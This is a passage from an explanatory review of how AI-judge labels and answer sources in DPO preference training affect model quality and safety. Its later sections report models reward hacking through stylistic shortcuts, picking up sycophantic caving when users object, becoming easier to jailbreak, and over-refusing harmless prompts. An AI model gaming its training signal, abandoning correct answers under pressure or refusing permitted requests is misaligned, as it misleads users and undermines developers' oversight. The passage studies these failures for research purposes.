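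These gains warrant caution. The developers compared settings for the weights by accuracy on the HH-RLHF test pairs, which may have inflated the results. With 2,000 AI-labelled pairs, the gated method reached only 52.8% and 50.2%, below supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference accuracy also does not measure safe behaviour, even though the pairs concerned harmlessness. It reflects which of two existing answers a model gives a higher probability, and the trained models were never asked to respond to a harmful request.

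Other methods give every label a probability of being wrong. RE-PO alternates between estimating these probabilities and training the model on labels weighted by them. FA-DPO lets the flip probability depend on the features of a pair. The estimate can be a direct use of Bayes' rule. Suppose the current model puts the chance that A is better at 90%, the label says B, and labels from this source are wrong 20% of the time. The probability that the label is right is then

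$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

so the pair gets a weight of 0.31. Had the label said A, its weight would have been 0.97. Ordinary DPO does the reverse and gives more weight to labels that contradict the model. RE-PO's developers tested it on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

All of these methods assume that a model's existing preferences help identify wrong labels. This is risky in safety training, where the developer is often trying to change those preferences. If the model tends to comply with some kind of harmful request, the method treats a correct label in favour of refusal as an error and discounts it. The method also treats wrong labels as reliable when the model shares the judge's mistake about medication doses.

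### Calibrating the judge on human labels

A sample of human labels can supply information that neither the judge nor the target model has. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding the sample to a large AI-labelled dataset does not generally remove the judge's bias. They instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and then subtract it.

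Their main method, debiased DPO or DDPO, first computes the ordinary loss on the AI-labelled pairs. The judge then labels the *n* human-labelled pairs as well, so that each has a human label *Z* and an AI label *Ẑ*. The difference between the losses under the two labels gives an estimate of the bias:

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\ell(\hat{Z}_i) - \ell(Z_i)\right]$$

Training minimises the AI-label loss minus this estimate. The weight *w_i* is larger for answers more typical of the AI-labelled data, because different models may have written the answers in the two datasets.

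Where the judge and the human agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it equals the DPO margin in favour of the human's choice, which follows from the shape of the logistic function. In the medication example, let *m* be the margin in favour of the helpful answer. The AI labels contribute −log σ(−*m*), which pushes *m* down without limit. If the weights are 1 and both datasets have the same mix of topics, the correction contributes −0.8*m*, because the judge and the human disagree on 80% of the pairs. The sum is lowest where σ(*m*) = 0.8. The model ends up preferring the helpful answer to the same extent as the human raters, even though every AI label marked the other answer as better.

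This correction works only if the human labels are trustworthy and the sample covers the topic. If a kind of request appears once in 1,000 pairs, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it, and the correction would then leave the judge's mistake in place. The weights are also a weak point because they are ratios of the probabilities of whole answers, and these ratios can become very large or very small when two models write differently.

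Xia and colleagues also offer a version called DIPO, which directly estimates the probability that humans would prefer the model's answers, without DPO's assumption that each answer has a single reward that determines how often it is preferred. They report that both versions did better than training on a simple mixture of human and AI labels and came close to training on human labels alone. Their tasks were sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, none of which is a dedicated test of resistance to harmful requests.

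Human labels are expensive, so developers need to choose carefully which pairs to have labelled. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the most informative pairs can undo a judge's earlier calibration. For example, a judge might overrate long answers about code and underrate long answers about history. Its errors cancel on an even mixture of the two, so it looks unbiased, but the bias returns if the selection method picks mostly code.

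Their method, NAOD, models a judge's preference as the human preference plus a deviation particular to that judge, and estimates both together. On some pairs the two are hard to separate. If a judge likes long answers and the pool's better answers are mostly long, its choice of a long answer says little about what people want. NAOD therefore scores a set of pairs by

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}$$

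Here *A* is the information the labels would give about human preferences if the judge's deviation were known, *D* is the information about the deviation, and *C* measures how much the two overlap. The subtracted term is the information the developer loses by having to estimate the deviation. NAOD also gives more weight to information that would change the final model's answers. In the theoretical version, the judge labels the selected pairs and a separate human sample anchors the estimate.

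Du and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges. It reduced regret, the estimated loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the human one, by 29.1% on average compared with a similar selection rule that ignored the overlap. They also show that a poor model of the judge's deviation can cancel or reverse this advantage. Chatbot Arena reflects what users like in ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find errors on rare, dangerous prompts.

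### How accurate current judges are on hard comparisons

How much correction an AI judge needs depends heavily on the question. Some safety judgements now need little. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), human annotators marked each of 390 conversations with AI companions as safe or unsafe against a stated category of harm. Claude Sonnet 5 matched them with a kappa of 0.95 and GPT-4o with 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

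Comparisons that call for expert judgement are much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% among the judgements that a researcher called "strong".

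For the final test, the researchers kept only strong judgements, those with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another expert would match the label on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the others matched as few as about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

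If such errors were random, a developer would need about 25 times as many pairs from a 60% accurate judge as from a perfect one, and about 3.4 times as many from a 77% accurate human. But some were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. The effect was strongest when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about 4 of the other 18, while guessing would have matched about 9.

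The comparison with humans is not entirely even. The researchers, unlike the models, could talk to one another before settling on a score, but they had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest.

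Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on this task, although Baig and colleagues place them among the best models on general agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step tasks.

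## Whether the answers in a pair need to be good

When a judge correctly picks the better of two mediocre answers, the target model still trains on mediocre text. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found evidence that good answers matter more than AI preference labels. The delta learning hypothesis, proposed a year later, holds almost the opposite view, that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model as long as one answer in each pair is reliably better than the other.

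### Imitating the judge instead of using its labels

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts. They used only 10% because imitating more answers had added little. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 or Claude pick the better one, and trained the model on these choices with DPO. They did not check how this affected safety, but later work found that pairing a stronger model's answers with the target model's own can harm safety.

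They measured success with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the test, using the same prompt template, which should have favoured the preference-trained models. Preference training raised win rates by more than 10 points for some models, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels.

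But imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well. When GPT-4 both wrote the first-stage answers and judged the pairs, preference training added little or nothing, and the same was true of Claude. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the first-stage answers.

Sharma and colleagues used a simulation to suggest why imitating a teacher can work better than training on preference labels. A student chose among 100 answers and usually picked one near the 40th percentile of quality, while its teacher usually picked one near the 80th. Perfectly accurate labels on pairs of the student's own answers improved the student, but it stayed well below the teacher because the pairs contained hardly any excellent answers to reward. This explanation fits the main experiment only loosely, because one answer in each pair in that experiment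 came from the teacher.

Another test suggested that the source of the pairs mattered less than the model being trained. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% after training on pairs built with its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs built with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0% on its own pairs and 47.6% on Mistral's. All these results concern how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

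### Pairs made from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built their preference data without a strong model. They used it to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, Ai2's 8-billion-parameter model after its imitation stage. For the next stage, Ai2 had used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues kept Ai2's prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced the answers and labels. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one.

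No judge compared the answers, so each label recorded only which answer came from the larger model. These labels were sometimes wrong, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them when the researchers later asked it to label the same pairs.

After DPO on these pairs, the Tülu model's average score on 11 tests of general ability rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Ai2's more expensive data had raised it to 63.0. The trained model scored well above Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers and averages 57.5. Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's gave an average of 62.9. Pairing chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B with answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised the Tülu model's average to 59.3, although Qwen 1.5B averages only 45.8.

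A model can improve by learning from pairs of weak answers, even when imitating the better answer in each pair makes it worse. In a pilot study, researchers filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A toy experiment with Llama 3.2 3B shows the effect more clearly. The model averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before training, and the researchers trained it on answers with only two or three.

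| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings over two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings over three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one three-heading answer over another | 6.1 |

The model was trained on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred over one with two. It learned that more headings were better and began turning nearly every word into a heading, even though no training answer had more than three.

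These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 ones. Sharma and colleagues found that preference training added little when a model had already been trained to imitate answers from strong models. The Tülu model had been trained that way, yet it gained six points from preference training. Geng and colleagues used about six times as many preference pairs and a much broader set of tests, but neither study shows which difference mattered.

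### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for a much simpler problem, sorting inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The cosine of that angle, α, is 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for guessing. Its value is α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse teacher.

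Training moves the student towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's, so on average the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Each teacher's direction has a correct part and an error part at right angles to it. The correct part has length α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one, so the difference has a correct part of length α_c − α_r. This is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student.

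Subtraction also leaves some error. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where *s* measures how closely the leftover error lines up with the student's own mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so *s* is usually close to zero.

If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. In 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically only about 0.01 in size, so the student improves. But if training goes on too long, the student will also learn the teachers' errors.

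The argument depends on those errors being unrelated to the student's. Real language models often learn from similar text, so they may share mistakes. Two models from the same family can also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, and a student trained on pairs of their answers will learn those differences too.

### The level of the chosen answer or the gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to score several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied the quality of the chosen answers and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the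 same chosen answers increased it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also derived the model that DPO would produce if it minimised its loss completely. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones, with the two answers in a pair drawn independently. The result is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, the formula reduces to π_w, the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. But developers usually set β much lower. At 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to the rest. Real training stops far short of that, but the formula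 helps explain how a model can go further than its examples, as it did with the headings.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as the student's own. Both teams' results would make sense if most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already wide enough and their worst chosen answers were below the student's level. The teams measured quality on different scales, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether this was the case.

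A rough comparison suggests that chosen answers need not be excellent. Pan and colleagues raised the Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 36.5 by training it to prefer the best UltraFeedback answers over the worst. With a different mix that included 10% on-policy data, the score reached 39.4. Geng and colleagues raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1 with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, though they used different prompts and many more of them.

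Very good answers can do harm as the rejected half of a pair. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family, and it performed worse than before. Both answers in a pair became less probable during training, a case of likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

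Correctness is only part of what makes a pair useful. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from about 71.1 to 73.0 when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one was wrong, and to 71.9 when both were wrong. It improved slightly even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was correct. The model may have learned from the quality of the reasoning, but some of the gain may also have had little to do with which solution was marked as better.

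### Later use, and what else the gap teaches

Ai2 adopted the method for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* reports that training the model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, so the developers used the same Qwen3 32B answers as the chosen ones and paired them with poorer answers. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

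For the smaller model without long reasoning, Ai2 combined two kinds of preference pair and found that they helped in different ways. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the answers from a pool of 23 models.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from fixed pairs of models. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on Ai2's original preference data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, and its average score on four general tests rose by 4.80 points. When they kept the prompts but had one larger and one smaller model write all the answers, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across the pairs they tried.

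They blame features that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share *p_c* of its answers and the smaller in a share *p_r*. Someone who looked only at headings could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

If the shares are 90% and 30%, that is 80%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower it. The target model can reduce its loss by learning the style and ignoring the quality. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers on a set of mathematics questions. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of the four models tested, but left them well below the results with judged data.

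These findings conflict with an earlier test by Geng and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did as well when trained on pairs from two Qwen models (55.0) as when trained on Ai2's judged data (54.8). The studies used different target models, generators and benchmarks, so it remains unclear how far fixed pairs can replace a judge.

A fixed pair can also pass on a behaviour that almost never appears in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, which is the increase mentioned earlier. Qwen3 32B abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and training only on pairs of their answers produced a rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the 0.6B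 model's answers were always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Only 4% of the preference data consisted of multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found no clear case of a model caving in to a user. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. The tendency was apparently spread thinly across the dataset, so a developer reading through the pairs would probably have missed it.

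### What happened to safety

The main delta learning results concern general ability, as do those of Sharma, Pan, Curci, Lee and their colleagues. But Geng and colleagues also report six safety tests in an appendix. Three measured how well the model refused unsafe requests. The other three measured its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

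| Preference data | General ability | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Ai2's judged data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

The recipe with the best general score produced the model least resistant to jailbreaks, though it still refused straightforward harmful requests. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1). Always choosing the larger model's answer therefore favors the model that is less resistant to jailbreaks.

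This cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), yet training on their pairs lowered the Tülu model's resistance by 8 points. Ai2's judged data also lowered resistance, so the researchers suspect that the shared prompts did little to teach safety. Alternatively, the model may lose more of its earlier safety training the more it changes. In these four cases, resistance fell further as general ability rose, but four are too few to establish a pattern.

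By contrast, the overall safety scores of Olmo 3's reasoning models rose slightly during preference training, from 64.8 to 65.3 for the larger model and from 65.8 to 67.7 for the smaller. Ai2 had included about 11,900 prompts from safety datasets at this stage. Extended reinforcement learning later produced a much larger improvement, raising the updated 32-billion-parameter model's score to 83.6.

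## Mixing answers from several models in safety training

Geng and colleagues trained models for general ability, and the models became easier to jailbreak. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained models specifically for safety, and the outcome depended heavily on where the answers came from.

The experiment covered six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and used DPO to train each model on each of the seven resulting datasets.

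### Seven ways to build the pairs

In the own-answer recipe, the target model writes several answers to a prompt. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected answers. The two pool recipes also use a reward model, but the answers come from several models. The smaller pool consists of the six target models, and the larger one adds GPT-4o and four bigger open models. An answer from any model in the pool can be chosen or rejected.

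In direct pairing, the target model's own answer is always the rejected one. The chosen answer comes from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the original dataset, where human raters preferred it to a different answer. Nobody compares the two answers before training. The last recipe is a baseline that keeps the dataset's original pairs and human labels.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 AdvBench requests. The first two columns of figures count answers that GPT-4o scored 5 for harmfulness, the maximum. The last column counts every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase.

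| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models | Average, by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own best over own worst | 16 | 14.3 | 54.2 |
| Best over worst of 11 models | 30 | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Original pairs, human labels | 27 | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Best over worst of 6 models | 26 | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o over own | 56 | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Larger model over own | 50 | 54.8 | 85.0 |
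| Human-chosen over own | 64 | 56.5 | 85.7 |

According to GPT-4o's scores, using a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the three kinds of direct pairing gave the three highest. A model's own answers also did better when the researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. Adding more models did not always raise the rate, as going from 6 models to 11 lowered it for four of the six targets.

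To test general ability, Wang and colleagues ran separate training on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five benchmarks with every recipe. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes changed more. One Mistral model scored 10 points lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 11 points higher on TruthfulQA when trained on the GPT-4o pairs instead of the original UltraFeedback pairs. Researchers usually run all five benchmarks as multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write an answer, whereas the safety test did. The type of test may therefore explain part of the contrast between stable ability and unstable safety.

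### A shortcut through style

When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the target model, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the target model generated both answers, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, meaning that the model found a feature that predicts the labels without learning what makes an answer safe.

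Such a shortcut can lower the DPO loss with only small changes in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, cutting the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.05 requires a margin of about 3, which means the log-probabilities of the two answers must move apart by about 30. If each answer is 200 tokens long, an average change of 0.075 per token is enough. A model could achieve this by making GPT-4o's habitual phrasing slightly more likely and its own slightly less likely throughout, without changing whether it refuses or complies.

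The researchers checked for such a shortcut by training a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it gave nearly all chosen answers a score close to 1 and nearly all rejected answers one close to 0. On own-answer pairs, the two groups' scores overlapped. Across all the models and recipes, attack success rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. Models trained on very separable pairs had poor safety. The least separable pairs didn't give the best results either, perhaps because their answers hardly differed in safety or their labels contradicted one another.

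Models have recognisable writing styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, it identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This helps explain why a larger model from the target's own family was no better a partner than GPT-4o.

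Separability is a useful warning sign because a developer can measure it before paying for training, but it doesn't prove that a dataset is faulty. Refusals and harmful instructions look very different, so a dataset with perfect safety labels could also be easy to separate. A developer could distinguish the two cases by running the trained classifier on the same models' answers to harmless questions. If it still picks out the model that supplied the chosen answers, it is recognising style.

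### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Wang and colleagues tried to remove three obvious differences between the human-chosen answers and the target model's own. The starting attack success rate was 51%, which matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

The target model's answers to the safety prompts were noticeably longer than the dataset's, so the researchers matched the average lengths, and the rate went to 49%. They then deleted leftover formatting from the target model's answers, such as speaker names and stray list symbols, and the rate rose to 60%. Finally, they had GPT-4 rate how relevant each answer was to its prompt and kept only pairs with equal ratings, which gave a rate of 53%. With 100 test prompts, even the 9-point rise could easily be due to chance.

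The failures suggest that none of these features alone accounts for the shortcut, though a combination might. Matching average lengths still allows large differences in length within each pair. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports that its classifier stayed accurate even when the models were told to write to a set length and format. Having the target model rewrite the chosen answers in its own words would have been a more thorough fix.

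Another possible explanation involves no stylistic shortcut. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss can come to depend mainly on lowering the probability of the rejected answer. The chosen answer can become less probable too, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. In direct pairing, the rejected answer is always something the target model would naturally write, so training could bring the loss close to zero by moving the model away from its usual answers, without necessarily moving it towards safe ones. Reporting the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately would help show which explanation is right.

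### Whether the source or the label was at fault

Direct pairing both introduces an outside answer and drops the check on which answer is safer. The target models had already been fine-tuned on 50,000 safety examples, so they presumably refused some harmful prompts. Direct pairing labeled each of those refusals as the worse answer. That label was wrong whenever the outside answer complied. When both answers refused, the pair gave no signal about whether to refuse, and training on such pairs can even reduce refusals.

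The results for the human-chosen answers show how much this could matter. The baseline and one of the direct-pairing recipes use the same chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. In the baseline, human raters compared the two answers in each pair and liked the rejected one less. Replacing that rejected answer with the target model's own raised the average attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%. The chosen answers can't be the cause, since they didn't change, and text from outside models isn't harmful in itself, since the baseline contains nothing else.

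Two explanations remain, and both fit. After the replacement, the source of an answer perfectly predicted its label. The replacement also substituted an assumption for a human comparison, namely that the "chosen" answer was better than the target model's own. Raters sometimes have to choose between two bad answers, so the "chosen" one may be harmful while the target model's own answer is a refusal.

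Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that could have separated the two, in which a reward model chooses between the target's answer and the one from GPT-4o or a larger model, but their results tables contain no figures for it. Other evidence suggests that the labels are at least part of the cause. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs made Llama-3.1-8B safer than DPO on a larger unfiltered set. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 high-quality pairs gave an attack success rate of 24.0%, compared with 25.0% for 5,000 pairs from the full data.

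Comparing the model's own answers with the pools is the fairest test of the source alone, because a reward model ranked the answers in both. The averages are 14.3% for the model's own answers and 22.2% and 28.3% for the pools. This difference is much smaller than in the headline comparison with GPT-4o, and it is the better estimate of the effect of mixing sources when someone checks the labels.

### How far to trust the attack rates

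For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between own answers and the pool of six could be luck, since 16 successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%, and 26 successes with a rate of about 18% to 35%. For Llama-2-7B, where the rates were 10% and 39%, the difference is far too large to be luck. Own answers also did better than both pools on all six models, but these results are not independent because all six were tested with the same prompts and grader. The gap between own answers and direct pairing is too large to be due to chance.

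The two scoring methods disagree about which recipe is best. When answers are scored by refusal phrases, the pool of 11 has the lowest rate for five models and ties with own answers for the sixth. The pool includes several polished chat models that may well have taught the target models the stock refusal phrases. Mistral-7B-v0.3, after training on its own answers, left out those phrases 68% of the time, but GPT-4o gave only 3% of Mistral's answers a 5. Many of the other answers without stock phrases were probably refusals in other words. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) read six answers that a phrase list had not flagged as refusals, and four of them were refusals.

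GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, but they have problems too. In one published example, a model trained on human-chosen answers was asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. It described what the script should do but wrote no code, and GPT-4o still gave it a 5. A stricter grader might have found a smaller gap between recipes. Training on a model's own answers also gave the lowest average harmfulness score for every model, but for two models the lead over the pool of 11 was very small (1.30 against 1.32, and 2.39 against 2.46).

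AdvBench may also be a poor measure of damage to safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on Chatbot Arena votes cut refusals by only 1.6 percentage points on AdvBench, but by 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Wang and colleagues reported no test of over-refusal, so some of the safest models in their table may have become safe by refusing too much.

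### Later comparisons of own and outside answers

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, compared the two sources in supervised fine-tuning of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. To get refusals from a model that tended to comply, they told it before each harmful prompt that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier removed any answers that were still unsafe, and the model then trained on the rest.

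They also gave a mathematical argument for using own answers. Let *p* be the model's original distribution of answers, α the share of them that the safety classifier accepts, *p*⁺ the distribution of those accepted answers, and *r* any other distribution of acceptable answers. The distance from *r* to the original model, measured by KL divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

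The first term is the minimum change needed to make the model safe. If the classifier accepts 10% of the model's answers, this term is about 2.3. The second term is zero only when the training answers follow the model's own distribution of accepted answers, so training on an outside teacher's answers normally requires a bigger change. The refusal instruction also shifts the distribution, which adds back some of that extra change. The argument concerns how much the model has to change, and a smaller change is not necessarily safer.

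The table below compares this method with two datasets written by larger models. Each score averages three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Before training | Own answers | SafeChain dataset | STAR-1 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
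| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 |

Training a model on its own answers gave the best score for six of the seven models in the study. SafeChain, which uses the same prompts with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, made both of these Qwen models less safe than before. STAR-1 gave the best score for the seventh model, but it also made that model refuse 12% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% after training on its own answers.

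In these comparisons too, the answers differ in more than their source, most importantly in the instruction to refuse. When the researchers removed that instruction and kept only prompts for which all five of the model's own answers were safe, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3, slightly worse than with no training. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing that filter, so the remaining data mostly covered prompts the model already handled well.

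The study also trained each model on the other's answers, keeping the instruction the same. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points when it trained on refusals and ordinary answers from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. This is a clear exception to the rule that models learn safety best from their own answers. However, swapping answers reduced both models' reasoning ability, by 22.6 points for the Qwen model.

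An outside model can also help without writing the text. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own answers, then trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher that had been trained on safety material from the start. When they later fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a model with conventional safety training. They found that training on the teacher's probabilities was more effective than training on its text, but the two methods also used different forms of the loss, so the source of the text was not the only difference.

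### When own answers are not enough

Menezes and colleagues tried on-policy DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian model that complied with nearly every harmful request. They used the model's own refusals as the chosen answers and its own harmful answers as the rejected ones. Training accuracy reached almost 100%, but the trained model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

In the training log, the reward for the chosen answers rose by 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means that those refusals became roughly 5,000 times more probable. But a particular 50-word refusal may start out with a probability of one in many billions, so it stays improbable even after such an increase. In use, the first few words matter most, and the model was still more likely to start by complying. Low loss and perfect accuracy are therefore poor evidence of safety with on-policy data as well. The test was tiny and the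 model small, but two attempts with outside pairs also failed. The developers finally succeeded by training a second-generation model to imitate refusals directly, mixed with helpful answers. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues' models were trained to imitate 50,000 safety examples before DPO, which may be why some of the answers they generated were worth reinforcing. A similar condition seems to apply to general quality. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares a model's own answers with those in UltraFeedback, labels both with the same reward model, and measures length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

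| Model | Before DPO | After own answers | After UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 34.0 | 27.7 |
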